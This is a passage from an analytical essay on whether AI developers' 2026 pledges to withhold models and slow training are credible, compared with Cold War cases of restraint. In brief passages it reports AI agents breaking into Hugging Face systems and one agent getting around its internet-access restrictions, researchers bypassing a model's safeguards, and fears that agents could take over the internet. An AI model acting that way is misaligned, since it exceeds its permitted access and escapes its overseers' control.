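Ten days later, and three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as writing, "They wrote the legal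 predicate themselves and called it a brand." Others saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so it cannot be attributed to the publicity alone.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The company, which in April had needed people to believe that its model was exceptionally dangerous, had to persuade them in June that this bypass was not. The two claims are compatible, because the bypass had not unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the distinction was hard to convey to an alarmed government. Anthropic had not chosen this difficulty, which fits CSET's earlier warning that signals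 can be "inadvertently costly".

The government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers drew a lesson Anthropic had not intended, calling Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

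Competitors cooperated with Anthropic on defense but did not follow its example on release. Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing, and in June they began drafting a common scale with Anthropic for the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. It limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, but at the government's request, and Altman said the process was not quite optimal. Amodei had also resisted when officials asked him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He may have been right that the request had no technical basis, but his resistance showed that Anthropic wanted to decide for itself when to withhold its models.

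### How the four decisions compare

| | GPT-2 | LaMDA | Early Claude | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | Small; OpenAI had no product to sell | A late start against ChatGPT | The lead in consumer AI, by Amodei's account | Two months of general sales, plus credits and donations |
| Visibility at the time | High | Partial; Google showed the model | Very low | High |
| What outsiders could check | Selected partners tested the model; others rebuilt it | Little beyond a limited test app | Almost nothing | Partners and a government institute tested the model |
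| Commercial benefit of waiting | Publicity | Protection for the search business | Little that was visible | Publicity, early customers, perhaps time to add capacity |

All three developers could have reversed their decisions to withhold in a day, but releasing a model is sometimes much harder to reverse. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, anyone could keep a copy, so OpenAI could no longer choose to withhold the model. Anthropic, by contrast, runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents and could switch it off within hours.

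Anthropic's 2022 decision to withhold early Claude is the best evidence of sincerity in the table, because hardly anyone knew about it and Anthropic gained no publicity. But it could reassure almost nobody for the same reason. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview was far more visible, and outsiders tested the model much more thoroughly, but Anthropic had more to gain from the attention, which makes its sincerity harder to judge. Gorbachev's test moratorium had the same difficulty.

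### The model stays in use

Withholding a model limits what customers can do with it, but the developer can go on using it. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and its scientists later used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Developers also use models to help build newer ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal software, according to a summary from Fudan University.

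A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it, much as a country can keep a new weapon in its own arsenal and decline to export it. A competitor or foreign government would therefore be wrong to treat the model as a capability given up. This hardly mattered in 2019, because GPT-2 could do little useful work for OpenAI. But a model that can program well may widen its developer's lead while it is withheld, which a delay in training would not do in the same way.

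Internal use also leaves some of the danger in place. An unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company's own safety policy required it to publish an analysis of some models within 30 days of deploying them internally, and that it failed to do so for this one. Anyone can confirm that a model is not on sale by trying to buy it, but outsiders need the developer's records or people inside the company to find out what the developer is doing with it. Toner made a related argument in a Fortune op-ed, summarized by CSET, that government oversight that consists of testing models before release will miss the ones companies are already using themselves.

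## How did rivals read the AI slowdown pledges of 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond withholding finished models by delaying the training of new ones and calling on the rest of the industry to slow down. Observers still disagreed about the companies' motives. In his call for a slowdown, Amodei also asked the United States to hold back China's AI industry, and the Chinese government objected mainly to that request.

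### From July to November

Employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers acted first, signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that society might need the option to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight.

The same month, OpenAI halted development of new models after its agents broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, also cited early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability as a reason for caution. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

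In his first essay, published on September 12, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Google's AI leadership agreed within a day, Martin reported for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

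OpenAI halted training again in late September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. He also announced a trial rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits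 to how far AI may surpass people, and to have safeguards ready before each step up in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The two companies' announcements combined acts, promises and demands:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by November 30 | Gave embedded evaluators access; held back pretraining from November | Halted training twice; published internal measurements of its models' progress |
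| Promises | No pretraining of the next model before January; the trial 14-day wait | No return to training after the September halt without more safeguards |
| Demands on others | Evaluators and pacing for every frontier developer, by law; no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China | Common limits on capability for all frontier developers |

Only the acts and promises are unilateral restraint. Musk's reply was cheap talk, since it committed xAI to nothing.

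### What Beijing objected to

The harshest official Chinese remark linked to the September essay came from the commerce ministry on September 9, three days before Amodei published the essay. The ministry was answering US agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported the remark in that context. But Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The mistake probably arose because the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the remark and the essay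 in one article, judging by the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

The Chinese government responded on September 14, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to AP's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not object to slower development.

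Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wanted China to eventually accept limits on its own pace. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that this was contradictory, because Amodei needed China's cooperation while proposing to hold it back.

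The two positions are consistent if the aim is to slow down without losing the lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers Americans who fear falling behind by saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The combination looks very different to Beijing. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and all of them delay by six weeks. Their lead falls to about six and a half months. If tighter controls then set Chinese developers back by three months, the lead grows to nine and a half. China would then be further behind than if nobody had shown restraint, so a Chinese official could believe everything Amodei wrote about safety and still oppose the plan.

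The demand also weakened the pledge as a signal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models, so a company that cared only about its market share would ask for the same controls. And if the controls hold Chinese competitors back, Anthropic risks less by slowing down, whether or not it is sincere. NATO would have been slower to believe Gorbachev in 1988 if he had announced his troop cuts while calling for an embargo on the steel for NATO's tanks.

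Lifland would take the steps in a different order, pausing first, negotiating hard, and trying to slow China down only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right about the time needed, Amodei's demand puts that agreement at risk.

### Chinese voices that shared the concern

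Some of Amodei's critics also accepted part of his argument. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with him, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is, because this raises their valuations and their importance to governments. He also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. China's leaders have also warned about AI, although they tend to locate the danger abroad. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

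Even in its angry statement of September 9, China's commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States, though it also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation. Later that month, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers.

OpenAI's September halt provides a rough comparison, because OpenAI announced it without demanding anything of China. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, described the incident, how quickly OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and what the company had fixed. It mentioned widespread concern about AI safety but did not accuse OpenAI of a hidden motive. In November, *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, explained OpenAI's proposal for common limits at length and in mostly neutral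 terms. It also noted outsiders' suspicion that OpenAI wanted the limits to gain time for itself.

Two articles are weak evidence, and a Chinese broadcaster has little reason to attack a story about an American company's accident. Still, the contrast fits the view that the demand for controls on China provoked more of the September reaction than the idea of a slowdown did.

### Washington, investors and competitors

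The demand for chip controls, which Amodei may have hoped would make a slowdown acceptable in Washington, did not persuade President Trump. On September 14, Trump said calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Later that month he told reporters the country would not be "putting on brakes". David Sacks, a former AI official in his White House, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition.

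The administration was more receptive to steps that did not require anyone to slow down. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

Investors had reason to dislike a slowdown, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. The fall is modest evidence that some investors thought a slowdown might happen, since they would have had no reason to sell if they saw the essay as only an advertisement for AI. But fear of accidents or new laws could also have caused the fall. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

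The agreement among competitors was striking but carried little risk for them. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. A company in that position can safely endorse a joint slowdown, because it loses no ground to competitors if one happens and has still shown the public that it is concerned if none does. Martin says the public was already becoming more worried because of the Hugging Face incident, reports of attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons, and people's own experience of how capable the models had become.

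### Expansion, share sales and rules for everyone

On September 18, the Global Times made the most detailed case that the pledges were propaganda. It concluded that the American executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance", and argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. Anthropic's essay had appeared the day after news of its plans for an IPO that could raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years.

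The timing of the share sale proves little by itself. Amodei can hardly have written a long essay in a day, though he would have known about the sale before it was reported. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested a more specific motive. He said that if Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, the company could describe this to investors as responsible leadership. That would make a slowdown useful even to a company with no interest in safety.

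The computing contracts are harder to interpret. Anthropic needs a lot of computing power just to serve its customers, so it could keep buying more while improving its models more slowly. But the contracts also make idle machines expensive. The Global Times put Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone at about $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $1.7 billion over six weeks, so Anthropic would have strong reason to use the capacity for something else during the delay. To estimate how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, an observer would have to find out how it used that capacity.

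The newspaper's best point in September was that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, which The Wall Street Journal had also noted. The November delay partly answers that criticism.

The charge of regulatory capture has some force because large companies can more easily afford audits and safety tests. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that the rules would slow competitors more than the leaders, which would be true even if Amodei did not intend it. But his November proposals include terms that a company seeking protection would normally resist. He wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes exempting companies from liability for harm because they complied with it. He also proposes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, which would restrict the companies closest to building such systems.

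### A limit that might stop a competitor first

OpenAI's proposal raises a similar question about who would bear the burden. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower scores are better. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest GPT-6 models below 0.8. Models began solving a series of hard mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further capabilities that nobody can yet foresee to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior.

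Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90 units, and the score is the error per token. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their models score 0.90 and 0.72. A simple limit at 0.75 would stop only the second company, although its model is no better.

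That looks more like a flaw in a first draft than a trick, since Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements". OpenAI did give something up by publishing the figures, which Pachocki acknowledged showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian commentator Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposals that Altman and Brockman published eight days later "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair as long as the companies have not agreed on a number.

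### How much did the delays cost?

Lotz reported that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The admission is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would also want its sacrifice to look large. Whether Anthropic's delay was a sacrifice depends on what it would otherwise have done in November and December.

Readers of the forum LessWrong were discussing how to interpret Anthropic's pause within hours, under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of their training, so that the delay would barely have slowed its work. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A third expected Amodei to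 keep his word for now, because cheating would destroy trust for a very small gain, but was less sure what he would do in the last few months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The third reader's argument is close to Kydd's. An impostor also cooperates when the early stakes are small compared with the later ones. So even if Anthropic keeps its promise for six weeks, that is weak evidence of what it would do if a decisive advantage were within reach.

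Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI halted training after an incident, when even a company that cared only about its reputation might have stopped to fix the fault. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of its general disposition, if the company really postponed work. OpenAI told the public more about its reason for stopping, and its halt is better evidence that a company will stop when something visibly goes wrong.

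Employees' concern also supports the view that the pledges were sincere. On November 24, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Outsiders can infer that the fear was not invented for advertising. The report does not establish that executives share the fear, because a chief executive who did not might still slow down to keep his researchers from leaving. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes does not, and that it is sometimes unclear whether it had a choice.

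The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. If Anthropic trained a frontier-advancing model every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of each cycle, and its researchers could keep using the previous model during it. The wait is also only a trial. The rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and which models count is open to argument.

### What each reading predicts for early 2027

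If Anthropic begins pretraining in January, that will fit both readings, because a sincere company would start once it had met its new standard for security and alignment, and an insincere one would start once it had collected the publicity. Anthropic's choice will be more informative if the work is unfinished in January. If the pledge is sincere, Anthropic should extend the delay, even if a competitor has just released a better model, whereas if it is propaganda, Anthropic should start anyway and declare the standard met. Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium also became more informative with each extension, because the Soviet Union had missed more tests.

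If Anthropic finishes another frontier model this winter, the 14-day wait should produce evidence sooner. A sincere company would keep to the wait under pressure and publish what it learned. A company that wanted only the announcement would be tempted to decide that the new model did not advance the frontier, or to end the trial quietly after its share sale.

OpenAI's models already score below 0.8 and are improving, so they may approach the range that worries Pachocki before the industry has agreed on anything. If he and Altman mean what they propose, OpenAI should commit to a provisional numerical limit, or at least explain what would make it stop. If the proposal was mainly a way to gain time or goodwill, its models will probably pass 0.70 while the companies are still discussing how to measure it.

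Chinese officials will probably pay more attention to Congress. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and a law to pace AI development. If Congress passes the chip bills but the pacing law stalls, China will face new restrictions while American companies remain free to resume full speed. Anthropic could still reduce Beijing's suspicion a little by continuing its own restraint without the law, but it would already have helped obtain the controls that Beijing most resents.

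## Did rivals respond to the restraint or to something else?

Outsiders came to accept Gorbachev's troop cuts and South Africa's disarmament as real, while Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet test halts met mostly with disbelief.

| | Nixon, 1969 | Soviet test halts, 1958 and 1985–87 | Troop cuts, 1988–91 | South Africa, 1989–93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an insincere sender | Low; it could keep seed cultures | Low in 1958; rose with each extension after 1985 | High; it lost forces needed to invade | Moderate; it lost the bombs but regained trade |
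| Visibility | High | High | High | None until 1993 |
| Outside checks | Weak until 1991 | Good for large tests | Good; analysts followed divisions | Good; inspectors balanced uranium accounts |
| Ease of reversal | Fairly easy | Very easy | Easy for tanks, harder for disbanded units | Hard, though the uranium remained |
| Fit with other conduct | Mixed; American agents spread false reports | Poor in 1958, mixed later | Good once Moscow let its allies go | Good; apartheid was ending |
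| Follow-through | Complete | Testing resumed both times | Half done by autumn 1989 | Complete |
| Did the observers believe it? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, in stages | Yes, after inspection |

In both cases where outsiders believed the restraint, they could check it well. Follow-through seems to have mattered less, since many Soviet weapons scientists disbelieved Nixon's promise for its first two decades, although the United States has kept it for 57 years. But in both believed cases, the government was also under economic pressure and began its restraint as the Cold War was ending. Even if each of the six questions had only a yes or no answer, there would be 64 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. To find out why observers believed an act, historians need to know what each observer thought beforehand and when that changed.

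### Leaders who met Gorbachev and analysts who counted weapons

If observers learn from costly acts, as Kydd argues, officials who see the same acts should at least revise their views in the same direction. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this idea in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She studied how American officials judged Soviet aims under Jimmy Carter and in Reagan's second term, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

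Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of what observers look at in a rival. The first is costly behavior, such as leaving a foreign war or signing an arms treaty, and the second is the size of the rival's arsenal. Her own account, selective attention, holds that political leaders rely on whatever seems telling to them, including vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on weapons counts, their specialty. She checked whether views changed when each account predicted they would, and what evidence officials gave for their conclusions.

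Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had revised their view of Soviet aims by mid-1988. Two steps that required significant sacrifice strongly influenced them: the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan that April, and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. But Reagan also kept citing his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds from Moscow", although it was a small sacrifice for a superpower.

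Until mid-1989, the intelligence agencies judged in their joint estimates that Gorbachev's initiatives were tactical, mainly on the basis of Soviet military strength. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall opened, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty on intermediate-range missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

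Reagan changed his mind about half a year before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, so the cuts cannot have caused the change. Bush had been Reagan's vice president throughout and knew the same record, yet he remained cautious until December 1989, even though the evidence had grown stronger in the meantime. The main difference was who was judging it. Bush's caution is hard to explain only by how much the Soviet Union gave up.

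Reagan's case cannot show how much the meetings mattered on their own, because Gorbachev's concessions grew over the same years, and Yarhi-Milo concludes that the two worked together. The effects of meetings and actions are easier to separate in the British case. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in 1938 and came away thinking him a man "who could be relied upon", although Germany had already seized Austria. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia and broke assurances he had given Chamberlain personally. A good impression can therefore persuade a leader even if the sender is insincere.

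Yarhi-Milo covers only Gorbachev's case among the four cases of restraint. Her explanation would fit South Africa less well, because foreign governments relied mostly on the inspectors' accounts of the uranium in that case.

### Old images of the rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that officials in general, not only ones like Dulles, fit new information into their existing image of a rival. He did not think this foolish in itself, because nobody can make sense of ambiguous reports without some prior theory. In a remark quoted by Yarhi-Milo, he also pointed out that observers disagree about which behavior indicates which aims. One official may therefore treat a costly act as proof of a rival's aims while another considers it irrelevant.

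Weinberger seems to have thought that Gorbachev's commitment to communism was the best guide to his intentions, and was still mentioning it in 2002. Reagan also called Gorbachev "a dedicated Communist", but liked and trusted him anyway. They disagreed about what Gorbachev's beliefs implied, so withdrawing more tanks would not have resolved their disagreement.

A hostile image of a rival can also be correct. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, distrusted Germany from the start and concluded by mid-1934, years before most of his colleagues, that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe.

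Policymakers' existing views of a rival are better at predicting who will resist its signals than who will be persuaded by them. Reagan, for example, began his second term with views of the Soviet Union closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, but he still changed his mind.

In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Larson attributed missed chances for agreement between Washington and Moscow partly to mental biases of this kind, and partly to ideology and the two countries' history. An observer can get around such biases by naming a test in advance, because it is awkward to ask for a step and then call it meaningless. In April 1953 Eisenhower listed a treaty on Austria, which Soviet troops still partly occupied, among the deeds that would show Soviet sincerity. Moscow signed one in May 1955, and Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva that July. Reagan's lists and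 his public calls for Moscow to leave Afghanistan worked in much the same way.

### Restraint out of weakness

All of these accounts assume that the sender had a choice. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic pressure did much more to change Soviet policy in the 1980s than scholars had thought. Growth had slowed while the military and the empire remained expensive. Western companies were spreading production and research across many countries, but the Soviet bloc was largely shut out of this process. In *Ideology and the Cold War* (2000), Wohlforth adds that standard realist theory predicts that a declining Moscow would appease the stronger superpower. He sees Soviet reluctance to pay for the use of force as early as the Polish crisis of 1980–81, before Gorbachev took office.

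If a hostile government would also have had to retreat, the retreat reveals almost nothing about goodwill, but it may still reassure a rival by making the government less dangerous. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the government is hostile at 60% and expects a hostile government to do 100 units of damage, for an expected loss of 60. The government then scraps half its forces because it cannot afford them, which cuts the possible damage to 50. The expected loss falls to 30, even though the rival still thinks hostility is 60% likely. To get the same reduction by persuasion alone, the government would have had to lower that estimate to 30%.

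Reassurance that comes from a state's weakness lasts only as long as the weakness does. Yoder argues that rivals worry less about a declining state's future intentions because they will become less vulnerable to it and because it probably already showed its aims when it was most powerful. The American analysts who feared in 1989 that Moscow only wanted time to recover were in effect doubting that its decline was permanent.

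Brooks and Wohlforth mainly explain why Gorbachev held back, which doesn't settle why Washington believed him. If Soviet weakness had reassured Americans, those who stressed it most should have relaxed first, but they were slower to do so. Yarhi-Milo finds that the intelligence agencies named economic decline as a leading reason for Gorbachev's cooperation and concluded from this that his long-term goals had not changed. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending, so they did not yet see a militarily weaker opponent. Reagan and Shultz changed their minds about Gorbachev while the American defense establishment still thought Soviet military power was growing.

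It is also unclear when the West learned of the Soviet decline. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses an account in which the decline became plain only in the early 1980s. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) questions the common charge that Western economists and the CIA failed to see where the Soviet economy was heading. The longer Western governments had known about the decline, the less it can explain a change of mind in 1988.

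Economic pressure may explain why Gorbachev cut the army, but he still chose which units to cut, and NATO could learn something about his plans from that choice.

### What experiments can separate

Survey experiments can vary one feature of a scenario, such as a rival's strength, and hold the rest constant, which historians cannot do with the Soviet Union of 1988. In two such experiments in April and May 2021, 4,575 American adults read about a tense rivalry with Russia in the Arctic in 2027. In the scenario, the Russian president announced that he was closing either one of his Arctic bases or most of them. Half the respondents read that he was known for preferring diplomacy, and half that he was known for preferring military solutions. The two experiments differed in which country was stronger in the region. The table gives the share of respondents who wanted the United States to close bases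 in return.

| | Russia closes one base | Russia closes most of its bases |
|---|---|---|
| United States stronger (nine bases to seven) | 37% | 45% |
| Russia stronger (nine bases to seven) | 18% | 44% |

The larger gesture had a much greater effect when it reversed the local balance of power. Where the United States was already ahead, it added only 8 percentage points.

Respondents were 31 points more likely to think a president who closed one base wanted peace if he was known for diplomacy, whichever country was stronger. This reputation also raised support for closing American bases, by 16 points from about 30% when the United States was ahead, but by less than 3 points from about 17% when Russia was ahead. Many respondents believed he wanted peace but still did not want to give up any bases. A larger gesture did not significantly narrow the gap between hawkish and dovish presidents,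 though the experimenters had expected it to.

*Quick on the Draw* found a bias toward bad news in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took another country's mobilization of a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. This is compatible with the Arctic results, since people may support matching a large withdrawal simply because they feel safer, even if they don't see it as conciliatory.

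Kertzer and colleagues ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so costly signals increased disagreement. This supports Jervis's view that people interpret a rival's actions through the image they already have of it, more than the idea that a costly act is convincing on its own.

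Many players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games were too suspicious of each other, even though they had no shared history. Across 8,046 observations, sincere players refused to cooperate 43.4% of the time in first rounds where cooperating was the rational choice. Even when two in three players were sincere, sincere pairs reached mutual cooperation in the second round at most 54% of the time. Players behaved much the same in late games as in early ones, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Yoder and Haynes think that assuming the worst is a trait that only some people have.

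### Can students and voters stand in for governments?

Experiments are most directly useful for studying the public, whose opinion can push a government toward or away from reciprocity. They are a less certain guide to how officials think. The Arctic researchers repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics, and reached the same conclusions. Earlier experiments have also mostly found that elites and ordinary citizens react alike.

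Yoder and Haynes used mainly economics students, who probably understood the incentives better than most people would. They cite earlier research in which students differed significantly from military officers in their choices and in how they gathered information. If officials reason more carefully than students, they should also find costlier signals more convincing, but the students' high failure rate may overstate how often governments would fail.

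An experiment also leaves out much of what governments do. Every participant reads the same few paragraphs or sees the same payoffs, and decides within minutes. In Washington in 1988, the president and his intelligence agencies were working from different evidence, because he had met Gorbachev while they were counting missiles. The respondents also weren't fed forged secrets, as Moscow was by American intelligence after 1969.

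### How a new case could tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things about who changes their mind, and when:

- If costly acts produce belief, most observers should move in the same direction after a step that an impostor could not afford, and hardly move after a friendly summit.
- If personal impressions matter most, leaders who have met the sender should change before their analysts do, and a new leader may start again from suspicion.
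- If old images decide, what officials thought before the act should predict how they interpret it, and the gap between them may grow.
- If observers respond to weakness, their alarm should fall along with the sender's capabilities, even in papers that still call the sender hostile, and should return when the sender recovers.

None of the four cases combines a strong sender with good verification, so a new case that did would be the most useful. The United States was strong in 1969, but Moscow could check very little. The Soviet Union in 1988 and South Africa in 1993 were easier to check, but both were under pressure. A leading AI developer that slowed down while it had money and chips to spare, and let outsiders confirm it, would come closer to combining the two. A developer that slowed down because it was short of computing power would raise the same doubts that Gorbachev did.

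Researchers would also need the rival's private assessments, with separate judgments of what the sender could do and what it wanted. Assessments written before the act would be the most valuable, because an observer who has already recorded what a hostile sender would never do cannot easily change that standard later. American analysts wrote such an assessment two weeks before Gorbachev's speech at the UN.

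## Are the cases cited for AI a fair sample of history?

Four cases of restraint can't show how often governments hold back or how often rivals respond, because they aren't a random sample. They are well known because the governments announced them and people argued about them afterwards. Selection bias arises when the way cases were picked, or survived in the record, is related to the answer, and it could distort the history of restraint in either direction. Restraint was more common than it looks if people forget abandoned technologies, but it is harder than it looks if governments mostly abandon what they don't need.

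### The technologies nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint. They remember new weapons and failed arms control more than weapons that nobody built. Some decisions left no public record. When people come across an abandoned technology, they may assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

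Maas cites many examples of restraint and, in comments online, put the longlist at about 160 candidate cases. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material intended as a weapon. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

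Some of Maas's 160 cases involve no decision to hold back a technology. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time were also a serious handicap. He says that many of the cases need much more analysis, and that his scores for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI are subjective.

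Maas also warns that motives are hard to separate. Governments dropped some technologies because they seemed too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting. He sees genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. He concludes that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, but does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

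### Giving up what one doesn't need

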